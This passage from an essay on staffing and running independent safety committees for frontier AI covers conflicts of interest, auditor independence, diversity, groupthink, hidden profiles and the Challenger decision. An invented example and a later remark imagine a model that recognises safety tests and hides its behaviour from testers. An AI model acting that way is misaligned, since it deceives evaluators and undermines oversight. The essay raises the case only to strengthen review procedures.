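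He also suggests comparing what experts say about their own experiment with what they say about other people's risks. The physicist Lisa Randall, who supported the LHC, called the chance of its making dangerous black holes "essentially nonexistent". But when writing about the financial crisis, she argued that even unlikely events need attention if they could do enough harm, and that experts can be shortsighted and have conflicts of interest. Randall noticed the tension herself and admitted she did not quite know how to deal with it. An AI committee could run a similar test by giving a developer's safety researchers a rival's safety case and seeing whether they accept arguments they make for their own models.

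One objection to Johnson's test is that outsiders who cannot follow the evidence cannot judge the danger. They can study the reviewers' incentives to learn how far to trust them, but they learn nothing about the system itself that way. CERN's reviewers had a stake in the answer and were very probably right. If almost every expert has some connection to the experiment, the test gives outsiders reason to doubt good assessments as well as bad ones, and a judge who stopped every project whose reviewers had a stake in it would stop nearly all of them. Critics have incentives too, such as publicity.

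I think the RHIC episode supports this reply.

 

A judge who examined only the panel members' careers would not have noticed that the panel misread its own limits. Kent noticed because he could follow the calculations and had not written either safety paper. For an AI system, statisticians, computer security specialists and academic machine learning researchers might be in a similar position. A committee can still look at incentives to work out which parts of a safety case need the hardest checking.

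### Would the builders know when to stop?

People can also be attached to a project for reasons other than money. Some people who hoped to build "Friendly AI", meaning AI that reliably serves human interests, argued that a team should first investigate whether this was feasible and safe, and then decide whether to go ahead. In *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?*, a post from about 2012, Wei Dai worried that even the investigation could be dangerous. The team might overestimate its abilities or be reluctant to abandon years of theory, and its members might grow attached to their status as researchers in the field. If the team did decide to give up, members who disagreed could leave and start their own projects, taking dangerous knowledge with them.

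One commenter pointed out that the people who understand such a project best may also be the most likely to identify with it. William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, writes in *Principles for the AGI Race* that, at a minimum, people without a conflict of interest must take part in any decision that risks disaster. He would not rely on the safety staff alone, because people who have worked hard to build something and make it safe find it hard to think critically about how it could go wrong.

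Saunders also describes insiders improving a rule. An early draft of OpenAI's safety framework did not say whether the company would release a system that it knew posed a "Critical" risk, the highest level. A senior executive asked whether staff could imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should commit to not releasing such a system unless it could first reduce the risk, and the company adopted that commitment. Saunders says many or all of those who spoke up later left. This is one former employee's account, and he resigned because he had lost trust in the leadership, but it suggests that a committee cannot count on its most critical insiders to stay.

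Under his rule the committee loses little expertise, because the builders can still take part and explain their evidence. The rule does not specify how many disinterested members there should be or whether they should have a vote. A committee of nine with one disinterested member would satisfy it, and the other eight could outvote that member every time.

### Do financial ties change votes?

The best evidence on whether a financial stake affects verdicts comes from the committees of outside experts that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new drugs. Genevieve Pham-Kanter, in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. For members with a financial interest only in the company seeking approval, the odds of voting in its favour were 1.49 times those for members with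 no ties. If a member with no ties had a 50% chance of voting in favour, a member with such an interest would have a 60% chance.

The odds of voting in the sponsor's favor were 4.97 times as high for members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor and none of its competitors as for members with no ties. That would raise a 50% chance of a favorable vote to 83%. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors did not vote detectably differently from members with no ties.

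*How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014), a Milbank Quarterly press release about a study of these committees, reports that on average half of the meetings included someone with a financial conflict. Two earlier, smaller studies found no statistically significant link between financial ties and votes.

These figures do not prove that the money changed anyone's mind. A company may invite people onto its advisory board because they already like its drug. Members with ties may also know more, since companies want to hire the best specialists. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) therefore tries to estimate each member's skill separately from any bias. If the best-informed members have the most ties, a committee that excludes them may make more mistakes. Pham-Kanter does not favour excluding everyone with a tie, and told Relias Media that a simple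 tally of ties would "lose some good along with the bad".

Even if conflicts of interest bias individual votes, they may rarely change a committee's recommendation. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, reports on a study by Joseph Golek and James Cooper, which found that committees with a conflicted member recommended approval 70.0% of the time and committees without one 69.1%. Golek and Cooper also used share prices to identify which recommendations surprised investors, who had almost the same information as the committees. Committees with a conflicted member made up most of the sample but produced only 42% of the surprising recommendations for approval.

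The two studies are compatible. At a typical meeting only about 13% of members reported a conflict, so their votes could change the outcome only when the rest were closely divided. As Gaffney mentions, a weakness of Golek and Cooper's method is that it does not track which drugs later proved unsafe. A conflicted member can also sway colleagues during the discussion, which a count of votes would not reveal.

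An AI committee could easily have a higher proportion of conflicted members than a drug committee, because fewer people understand the systems. Owning stock in the developer would be the clearest equivalent of an exclusive tie to one drug company. Ties to several drug companies seem to balance each other, but ties to several AI developers may not. A developer gains if the committee refuses a rival's model, but all developers lose if the committee becomes stricter with everyone.

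### The auditors of Gujarat

A field trial in India tested what happens when the conflict itself is removed.

 Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to try another arrangement. They took 473 factories and randomly selected about half of them for a package of four changes:

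1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

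Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new package reduced these false reports by 80%. The factories responded by polluting less, and the dirtiest ones made the largest cuts.

For audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time, Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found the same improvement. The same firms reported more truthfully when the factory no longer hired and paid them and someone checked their work, so the trial had not simply replaced dishonest auditors with honest ones.

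The old system already barred an audit firm from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the licence of an auditor who filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the cost of doing one properly, which suggests that some auditors were not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. They combined them because higher pay without checks would leave room for bribes, checks without random assignment would still let auditors win customers by being known as lenient, and random assignment at too low a fee would not pay for the measurements.

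Only part of the package would transfer to AI. Nobody can check a committee's estimate of the probability of extinction the way a second team can re-measure a factory's pollution within days. But engineers could repeat a random fifth of a developer's tests, and the committee could reward evaluators whose results held up. Random assignment also requires a pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and far fewer organisations can evaluate a frontier model. Paying auditors from a shared fund would not require a large pool. If AI companies choose and pay the outside auditors they have promised to hire by the end of 2026, they will repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

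### Do different minds beat the best ones?

Independent members could still all think alike. In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem they summarised as "diversity trumps ability", and people often cite it as a reason to choose varied members over the most able ones. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example that meets the theorem's assumptions. In it, a problem has four possible answers, and each of three solvers can improve some answers but gets stuck on others.

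| Starting answer | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | Moves to b | Stuck | Moves to b |
| b | 0.50 | Stuck | Moves to c | Stuck |
| c | 0.75 | Moves to d | Stuck | Stuck |
| d | 1.00 | Stays | Stays | Stays |

If all four starting answers are equally likely, solver 1 is the best, averaging 0.75 while each of the others averages 0.69. Adding a second copy of solver 1 doesn't improve the result, because it gets stuck in the same places. But solvers 2 and 3, which are weaker individually but have different skills, average 0.81 when they take turns. Starting from a, solver 3 moves to b and solver 2 then moves to c.

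This is a real advantage of diversity, but the theorem generalizes it only under strong assumptions. All solvers must agree on how good each answer is, and none may make an answer worse. Unless the current answer is already the best, at least one available solver must be able to improve it. There must also be an unlimited supply of identical copies of each solver.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, uses a die to show how little the theorem adds to its assumptions. Each face stands for one of six solvers. If someone throws the die 50 times, the group of 50 will almost certainly include all six. If someone throws it 10,000 times and picks the best 50, the group will almost certainly consist of 50 copies of the single best solver. According to the theorem, the first group does better. But this in effect compares all six solvers with one of them, and the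 assumptions already guarantee that the six together always find the best answer and that the best solver alone sometimes fails.

Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation in which ten randomly chosen solvers did better together than the ten best. Thompson reproduced this result, but when she chose groups to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the median random group. She attributes the original result to randomness, which often improves search methods. Other researchers have defended the simulation. Romaniega proves a rival theorem, in which ability beats diversity under assumptions he considers more realistic.

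The most doubtful assumption for a safety committee is that members can recognise a better answer when someone proposes it. If one member suspects that a model is hiding its abilities, the others may have no way to check. Members may also disagree about how to weigh delay against danger, in which case they do not share a measure of success.

Research on groups supports a more modest case for diversity. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier studies in which diversity mattered more than individual ability when people estimated a quantity, but ability mattered more for difficult technical or mathematical problems. A safety committee has to do both kinds of task, so it would want people from several disciplines to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and the strongest specialists it can find to look for a flaw in the technical argument.

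Adding members may not help with the hardest questions. *The more the merrier?* found that large groups might not be preferable for complex problems where it is hard to show that an answer is right. Most questions about existential risk are like this, though the study looked at groups that pooled separate answers, not committees that deliberate.

### The case for lay members

Members of the public have an equal claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, and they usually have no career in the technology to protect. They can also make specialists explain an argument in plain words, which may expose a gap in it. But they may be unable to tell a sound technical argument from a confident one, and could defer to the experts they were supposed to check. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* warns against confusing different reasons for diversity. A lay member can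 make a committee more representative without making its estimate of the danger more accurate.

Lay members may not be independent either. FDA committees include a patient representative and a consumer representative. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that received money from drug companies. At 11%, the group received money from the sponsor of the drug under review, and the representative often did not disclose the connection at the meeting.

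Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether these connections affected votes. They think the FDA's disclosure form may be partly to blame, because the section that covers such connections has the vague title "Other Involvements" and takes up about 2% of the form. An AI committee that recruited its public members from campaign groups would need to ask who funds those groups, including whether any money comes from AI companies or from donors who want AI stopped.

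A committee could use lay members well by letting them help set the acceptance threshold and leaving specialists to estimate the probability.

### Google's council and the power to appoint

In 2019 Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise it on AI. The council was meant to meet four times a year, but Google closed it one week after the announcement, before it could give any advice. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) attributes the failure partly to the choice of members. Two of the appointees were controversial, and Google employees petitioned for their removal. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned publicly.

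Schuett and colleagues suggest that a separate formation committee with enough time and expertise should often choose the first board members, and that the board should then appoint their successors. If the company chose the successors instead, it could gradually change the board's direction. But board members may choose people who agree with them.

Outside members can lose their influence even when nobody objects to them. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of the ethics board at Axon, which makes tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board first. Their resignations drew public attention to the plan but effectively ended the board's work. An internal board might have heard of the plan sooner, because employees have better access to information. But managers can disband an internal board, and its members have less protection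 if they give unwelcome advice.

Terms of office affect independence too. Members of Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram, serve three years and can renew twice. A renewable term gives members a reason to please whoever decides on the renewal. A single long term would avoid this, but the committee would lose people once they knew the systems well. Schuett and colleagues would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, and never because of how a member judged a case.

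Members also need to be able to speak after they leave. OpenAI once had departing employees sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares worth millions of dollars. Saunders points out that the company could have dismissed a dissenting member of its Safety Advisory Group and then used such an agreement to stop that person from warning the public or the government. OpenAI took steps to undo the arrangement after it became public.

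### A second team to find the flaws

In 2000, eight years before Ord and colleagues recommended their blue and red teams, Kent proposed a similar split between a team that argues for safety and one that looks for flaws. He understood this approach to be common in analyzing large disasters. He thought physics needed it because scientists normally ignore an idea with only a 1% chance of being right. That habit saves time in everyday research, but a 1% chance of error is alarming when the mistake could destroy the planet.

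In his paper on RHIC, Kent questioned whether positively charged strangelets were always harmless. They repel ordinary nuclei, but the Sun's gravity is strong enough to overcome that repulsion. Engineers do send spacecraft towards the Sun, and one might carry a strangelet there in parts reused from a particle detector. Kent considered the risk small, but a team arguing for safety has little reason to pursue such possibilities.

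Dai's readers suggested similar schemes. Two groups could argue about whether a design is feasible, one for and one against, and then swap sides. Cryptographers do something like this when dozens of teams submit competing designs and attack each other's. Another reader described how publishers use two proofreaders to estimate how many errors both have missed. If one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 12 of the errors are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 12, or 25. Together they have found 23, so about two remain. The estimate is too low if both tend to miss the same errors, as two teams with the same training might.

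Dai objected that these schemes would at least double the resources a careful project needs and slow it down compared with careless ones. A frontier developer could afford the expense, but may struggle to find a second group of people who understand the model. This group would have a reason to be lenient if the developer paid them, and would report many trivial flaws if the committee paid them per flaw. A flat fee from a common pool, as in Gujarat, would avoid both problems.

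| Remedy | What the evidence shows | Cost in expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Worked in Gujarat as part of a package | High if few people are qualified; the best specialist may not be chosen |
| Pay from a common pool | Worked in the same package | Almost none, if the fee is high enough |
| Repeating a sample of tests | Worked in the same package | Moderate; needs a second set of evaluators |
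| Fixed terms | Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports | Experienced members leave |
| Disclosure of ties | FDA members who had reported exclusive ties still tended to favour the sponsor | Almost none |
| Excluding members with ties | No direct test; tied members may also be the most skilled | Potentially very high |
| Protected dissent | No direct test | None; may keep critical experts on the committee |
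| Second team | Kent found gaps that the RHIC panel had missed; no controlled test | High; needs two groups of specialists |

A committee could pay its members from a pooled fund and protect those who dissent from the start, because neither measure would lose it much expertise. Excluding everyone with ties to the developer would be a mistake while so few people understand frontier models. A better compromise is to let the developer's experts present evidence and answer questions, but give votes only to people whose income and careers do not depend on the developer.

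## What discussion does to the members' judgement

A member with no stake in the verdict can still misjudge the danger. Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, collected experiments on how people misjudge probabilities in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006) and asked what they imply for anyone assessing a global catastrophe. The experiments concern ordinary questions, such as how common different causes of death are or when students will finish their work. Yudkowsky knew of none on existential risk.

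### The errors members bring with them

People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can think of examples, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. In one experiment, people thought accidents killed as many people as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many. People who live on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they have known as the worst that could happen. Nobody remembers an extinction, so Yudkowsky expects people to underestimate the chance of one. When the risk is from AI, members may also remember films about murderous robots, which could raise their estimates or make the subject seem silly.

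Overconfidence is a bigger problem for a committee that has to tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from a risk of 1 in 100,000. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people general-knowledge questions with numerical answers, and had them give a range for each that they were 98% sure contained the true value. About 20 out of 1,000 true values should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. In a second experiment, people learned about these results and got feedback on their own ranges, but their new ranges still missed 19% of the time. When people in another study gave odds of a million to one or more that they were right, they were wrong one time in ten.

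Specialists can do as badly. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed, and each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer. None of the ranges contained it. Yudkowsky suggests treating an expert's "million to one" as nearer to twenty to one, unless it comes from accident statistics or a precise, well-confirmed model. The exception covers lottery odds and some physics, but nobody has either for a frontier AI system.

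People also respond weakly to the size of a disaster, which psychologists call scope neglect. Researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Kent's method of setting a risk limit multiplies a probability by the number of people who could die, and people who judge by feeling skip this step. Members can avoid this mistake by writing out the calculation, even if they then decide not to follow the result.

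A developer's account of a system's benefits can distort estimates of its risks. When experimenters told people more about the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power, they rated its risks lower, despite learning nothing new about those risks. The effect was much stronger under time pressure. A committee could therefore collect its members' risk estimates before they read the case for the system's benefits.

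Yudkowsky also noticed that people who would be horrified by a plan to destroy one country can discuss human extinction calmly, as if it belonged to a "separate magisterium" of myth and fiction. Yudkowsky admits that this is anecdotal. If it is right, members may judge a scenario by whether it makes a good story, and detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to be true. In the early 1980s, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance of both that and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher probabilities, which cannot be right, because two events together are never more likely than one of them alone.

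Detailed reassurances can mislead in the same way. If safety depends on seven independent things that each have a 90% chance of going right, the chance that all seven go right is 48%, and people usually guess higher.

Members who learn about these biases may just accuse each other of them. Yudkowsky warns that people tend to look for biases in their opponents, and says that anyone who accuses an opponent of bias should first show where the opponent has the facts wrong. The best reason to expect a committee to judge better than its members would alone is that they can correct each other's factual errors and supply missing facts.

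### Groupthink

Groupthink is the best-known explanation of why discussion fails. The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the word in 1971 to describe what happens when a group's drive for agreement overrides its appraisal of the alternatives. According to EBSCO's *Groupthink*, much of the theory came from case studies of groups that advised four US presidents. Janis wrote in *Group think* that its main principle is that the friendlier a group of policymakers and the stronger its team spirit, the greater the danger that members will stop thinking critically.

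Janis thought groupthink most likely in a close-knit group that has little contact with outsiders, whose members have similar backgrounds, and whose leader pushes a favoured plan. Stress and the lack of a settled procedure for comparing options make it worse. He listed eight symptoms. Members believe that the group cannot fail and that its cause is moral. They explain away warnings and hold crude views of their opponents. They keep their doubts to themselves, take silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who dissents. Some appoint themselves "mindguards" and keep unwelcome information from the group.

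A committee on frontier AI could easily meet most of these conditions. Its members would come from a small field, confidentiality would limit whom they could consult, and the developer would be waiting for an answer.

The theory of groupthink has been influential but little tested. Montgomery College's *Groupthink* counts fewer than two dozen studies of groupthink itself between 1972 and 1998. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, objects that textbooks present the theory as fact and that people have used it to explain events as different as the Salem witch trials and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, is more positive and considers the idea valuable for the research it prompted.

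Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues, in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, also considered the earlier experimental support weak, but they did produce poor decisions in the laboratory. They gave some groups a label to make them feel like a unit, and threatened the members' self-esteem. Groups that experienced both decided badly. In a later experiment, similar groups decided better if the researchers gave them an excuse for failure in advance. Turner and colleagues concluded that members were protecting a flattering image of their group, and that the excuse made this less necessary. A committee under public attack for approving a developer's last model would be in a similar position when it reviewed the next one.

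Closeness among members seems less dangerous on its own than Janis believed. In 1977 the psychologist Matie Flowers varied both how well group members knew each other and how their leader behaved, and only the leader's behaviour made a difference. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups of three a murder mystery to solve. Groups of strangers did best when every member had all the clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did best when each member had some clues the others lacked. Committee members usually know different things, so breaking up a group that works well together could do more harm than good.

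### Moving further in the same direction

Discussion tends to push members further in the direction they already leaned, an effect called group polarisation. This shift can be reasonable. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, describe three people choosing between options A and B, with seven arguments for A and four for B. Each person starts with three arguments for A and two for B, so all three lean slightly towards A. If they share everything they know, each will have all seven arguments for A and all four for B, and good reason to be more confident.

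But people can also change their minds without learning anything new. Stasser and Titus had groups of four students choose between three imaginary candidates for student president, one of whom had the most qualities that other students had rated desirable. When all four members read the same complete descriptions, 67% of students preferred this candidate before the discussion and 85% did afterwards. They had learned no new facts from each other, but they remembered fewer facts against the winner.

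In this case, discussion moved students towards the better choice. In other groups, Stasser and Titus handed out the facts so that a weaker candidate looked best, and support for that candidate rose from 61% to 75% after discussion. Growing agreement is therefore poor evidence that a committee is right. Discussion may turn a panel's slight initial support for a system into strong support, or its slight worry into refusal of a safe system.

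### Facts that only one member knows

A group has a hidden profile when the facts every member knows favour one option, but the members' combined facts favour another. Stasser and Titus created one in groups of four students. Each student read all four of the best candidate's faults but only two of that candidate's eight good qualities, and all of a rival's good qualities but only one of the rival's four faults. Together the four students had every fact, and the researchers had told them that their descriptions might differ.

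In an experiment by Stasser and Titus, 15 of 18 groups (83%) chose the best candidate when every member had all the facts. When the facts were scattered among the members, only seven of 38 groups (18%) did, and all seven happened to include at least two members who had preferred that candidate from the start. Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement to help, but groups whose members they had divided between two weaker candidates did no better.

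The same thing could happen to a committee on AI. In this invented example, a panel of five is reviewing a new model. All five have read three facts in the developer's summary, and four of them each know one other fact.

| Fact | Who knows it | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| The model did nothing harmful in 1,000 staged situations | All five | Approval |
| Monitoring software caught every forbidden act that testers planted | All five | Approval |
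| Staff have used the model for six weeks without an incident | All five | Approval |
| The model recognised many of the staged situations as tests | Member 1 | Refusal |
| The testers used an older, weaker model to plant the forbidden acts | Member 2 | Refusal |
| Engineers had switched the monitoring off for four of the six weeks | Member 3 | Refusal |
| The developer retrained the model after the tests | Member 4 | Refusal |

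Members 1 to 4 each know the same three facts in favour of approval and a different one against. Member 5 knows only the three in favour. If they voted now, all five would approve, and each of the first four would regard their own worry as a minor reservation about a strong case. If they pooled what they know, they would have four facts against and three in favour. They would also see that the first three warnings each undermine one of the reassuring facts, and that the fourth undermines the test results.

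The panel is unlikely to hear all four warnings when only one member knows each. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any particular fact they know. A fact that all five know then has an 83% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7^5), and a fact that only one knows has a 30% chance. The chance that all four warnings come up is 0.3^4, or less than 1%. On average, the panel would hear two or three of the reassuring facts, which everyone knows, and about one of the warnings.

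Members also respond differently to shared and unshared facts. The National Communication Association explains that colleagues cannot confirm a fact they have never heard, so they respond coolly and the speaker may not repeat it. People who mention familiar facts seem more competent. Wittenbaum, Hubbell and Zuckerman, in *Mutual Enhancement*, showed in three experiments that people tend to evaluate one another favourably for mentioning shared information. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* argues that people also fail to correct for repetition, so a fact that three members repeat may carry more weight than it should.

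In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles, in which members of a group each start with some facts the others lack. These groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full set of facts, according to the summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Larger groups talked for longer and spent more of the time on shared facts, but did not decide better. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of the decision depended only on how many of the unshared facts they discussed.

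These laboratory groups differ from a committee of experts because the experimenters chose facts that would mislead each member. In *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality*, Abele, Stasser and Vaughan-Parsons let senior business executives find their own information about job candidates. The executives also mentioned facts that several of them knew more than facts that only one knew, though apparently for different reasons than the laboratory groups. So experienced people have the same habit, but it may do less damage when nobody has chosen the evidence to mislead them.

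People still judge better after discussion than before it. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave people three hidden-profile problems. They were right 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% afterwards, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. Groups of AI agents had the same difficulty. On 65 problems, across 15 models, they were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Those models are now at least a year old, but the result is a reason not to assume that adding AI reviewers to a committee would solve the problem.

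### Following the votes already cast

If members vote one after another, the first few votes can decide the result even when most of the evidence points the other way. Economists call this an information cascade. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, each member has private evidence that points the right way two times in three, and all members consider approving a dangerous system as bad as rejecting a safe one. If the system is dangerous, there is a 1 in 9 chance that the first two members both have misleading evidence and vote to approve.

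The third member's evidence points to danger, but the two earlier votes suggest two pieces of evidence for safety. On balance, the system is twice as likely to be safe as dangerous, so the third member sensibly approves. The third member would have approved whatever their private evidence, so the fourth learns nothing from that vote and is in the same position, as is the fifth. All five approve, even if three of them have evidence of danger.

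In 1997 Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested for cascades, in which people follow earlier guesses even when their own evidence points the other way. Students each drew a ball in private and then announced in turn which of two urns they thought it came from. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier guesses made one possible.

A strict acceptance threshold may not protect a safety committee, because a member may assume that earlier voters applied the same threshold and had good reasons to think the system met it. Under a strict threshold, odds of two to one in favour of safety would not be enough for approval, since they still leave a one in three chance of danger.

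Members of the FDA's drug advisory committees used to vote in turn, but in 2007 the agency moved to simultaneous voting because it was concerned that early votes influenced later ones. The economists Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord later analysed votes from the older system and concluded that some members had followed their colleagues against their own assessment. Such influence is hard to establish, because members who have heard the same evidence will often agree anyway. Simultaneous voting is easy to introduce, but it removes only the influence of earlier votes, and members have usually heard each other's opinions by then.

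People can also stay silent because others do. Yudkowsky describes an experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley in which smoke entered a room from under a door. People who were alone reported it 75% of the time, groups of three reported it 38% of the time, and people sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it 10% of the time. In an unclear situation, each person looks to the others for signs of alarm while trying to appear calm. A committee member with a half-formed worry about a model may do the same, and decide from the others' apparent calm that the worry is unfounded.

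### The night before *Challenger*

The decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* shows several of these effects among capable people. The Thiokol engineers who opposed the launch had been worried for some time. Price relates that one of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned managers six months earlier that the seals in the booster rockets could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order".

On the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol and NASA held a conference call. The temperature was forecast to fall below freezing overnight, and the coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C). Thiokol advised NASA not to launch below that temperature. George Hardy of NASA said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, and his colleague Lawrence Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

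Thiokol then asked for a few minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague repeated their objections. The four senior managers in the room then made the decision without asking the engineers to vote. One of the four was the head of engineering, Robert Lund, who had opposed the launch until another manager told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When the call resumed, Thiokol recommended a launch, and none of the engineers objected. The most senior NASA officials responsible for the launch never heard about the argument.

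Boisjoly later testified that the usual burden of proof had been reversed that night, and the engineers could not prove the launch unsafe with the charts they had prepared. The charts focused on flights with damaged seals, and because one of those flights had taken off in warm weather, the link with cold looked weak. The presidential commission on the accident later added the flights without damage, using information that already existed on the night of the call. Seals had been damaged on all four launches below 65°F (18°C), but on only three of the 20 warmer ones.

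Many writers have called the decision groupthink. The label fits the private meeting, where a few managers under pressure from an important customer left the dissenters out of the decision. It fits the conference call less well, because that involved 34 people at three sites, and the engineers argued openly for hours instead of keeping their doubts to themselves.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan proposed a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers first found damage to a seal after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The design did not allow for any, but they analysed the damage, found reasons to accept it and flew again. The damage seemed more normal each time it reappeared and the shuttle returned safely. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, nobody knowingly broke the rules that night. Engineers in NASA's culture were expected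 to support their arguments with numbers, and Thiokol's engineers had incomplete data and a strong feeling that cold was bad.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the problem was groupthink, a better-run meeting might have stopped the launch. If Vaughan is right, most of the harm was done in the previous five years, and even a polite, well-organised meeting could have approved the launch by the same standards. Her account explains much better why the shuttle was still flying with seals known to fail. But Thiokol first recommended waiting that evening, then changed its mind within hours with the same standards and data, so the pressure and the private meeting must have mattered too.

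Vaughan's explanation is more worrying for an AI committee, because good discussion would not prevent the drift she describes. If each new model hides its behaviour from testers slightly more often than the last, a committee that compares it only with its predecessor could approve every one. Members can guard against this by comparing each model with a standard they wrote before the first review.

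Yudkowsky warns that hindsight makes disasters look easier to prevent than they were. To prevent the *Challenger* disaster, he argues, NASA would have had to act on every warning that seemed as serious as the one about the seals. In an experiment based on a real lawsuit, one group learned only what a city had known when it decided not to hire someone to watch a drawbridge. In that group, 76% thought a flood so unlikely that the city needed no precautions. Another group also learned that a flood had happened, and 57% of them judged the city negligent. Telling people to ignore hindsight made no difference. Yudkowsky's point applies less to *Challenger* than to most accidents, because the engineers singled out this danger beforehand and asked only to wait for warmer weather.

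### Procedures that bring out doubts

The simplest remedy is to have members write down their estimates before they talk. Neither the chair's opinion nor the first vote can then influence those estimates, and the committee can compare them with later ones to see how far the discussion moved people. According to PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a 2004 review found that people mention more facts that only they know if someone asks them to recall relevant information before the meeting.

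Writing down a verdict early can also make people cling to it. Yudkowsky cites a study of 24 people choosing between two job offers. On average, they put the chance that they would take the offer they favoured at only 66%, but 23 of the 24 took it. In hidden-profile experiments, members who already have a preference also discount facts that count against it, and almost half of all groups would fail for this reason even if they exchanged everything they knew. A committee should therefore collect and circulate facts first, then ask for probabilities, and leave the verdict until the end.

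The first number members see also affects their judgement. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel stop at either 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although the wheel obviously had nothing to do with the question. A developer's claim that a system carries a one-in-a-billion risk could similarly pull members' estimates towards that figure. Members could make their own estimates before they read the claim.

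In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer questions anonymously in writing, so nobody knows which answer came from the most senior member. A coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers, often with the reasons for them, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds. Forecasting tournaments on extinction have used a related sequence of private forecasts, discussion and revision.

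In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi. Delphi did better than ordinary discussion in five studies and worse in one, with two ties, and better than a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. They found no consistent evidence that it was better than other structured procedures. Delphi is a reasonable choice for estimating the probability of a catastrophe, but the studies had to use questions whose answers the researchers could check. Members may also move towards the average just because it is the average, so the coordinator should send out the reasons as well as the numbers.

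Part of the case for having the leader speak last comes from Flowers's experiment. Some leaders announced their preferred solution at the start, while others held back and encouraged everyone to contribute. Groups whose leaders held back proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. Speaking last requires no extra resources, but it helps little if everyone already knows the chair's opinion.

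Committees can also appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the favoured option. *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that groups with one made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but also had more personal conflict. The benefit may be smaller when the hidden profile is stronger. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues tested a related procedure, in which members acted as advocates, in *Information sampling and group decision making*. The procedure led groups to discuss more of both the shared and the unshared facts.

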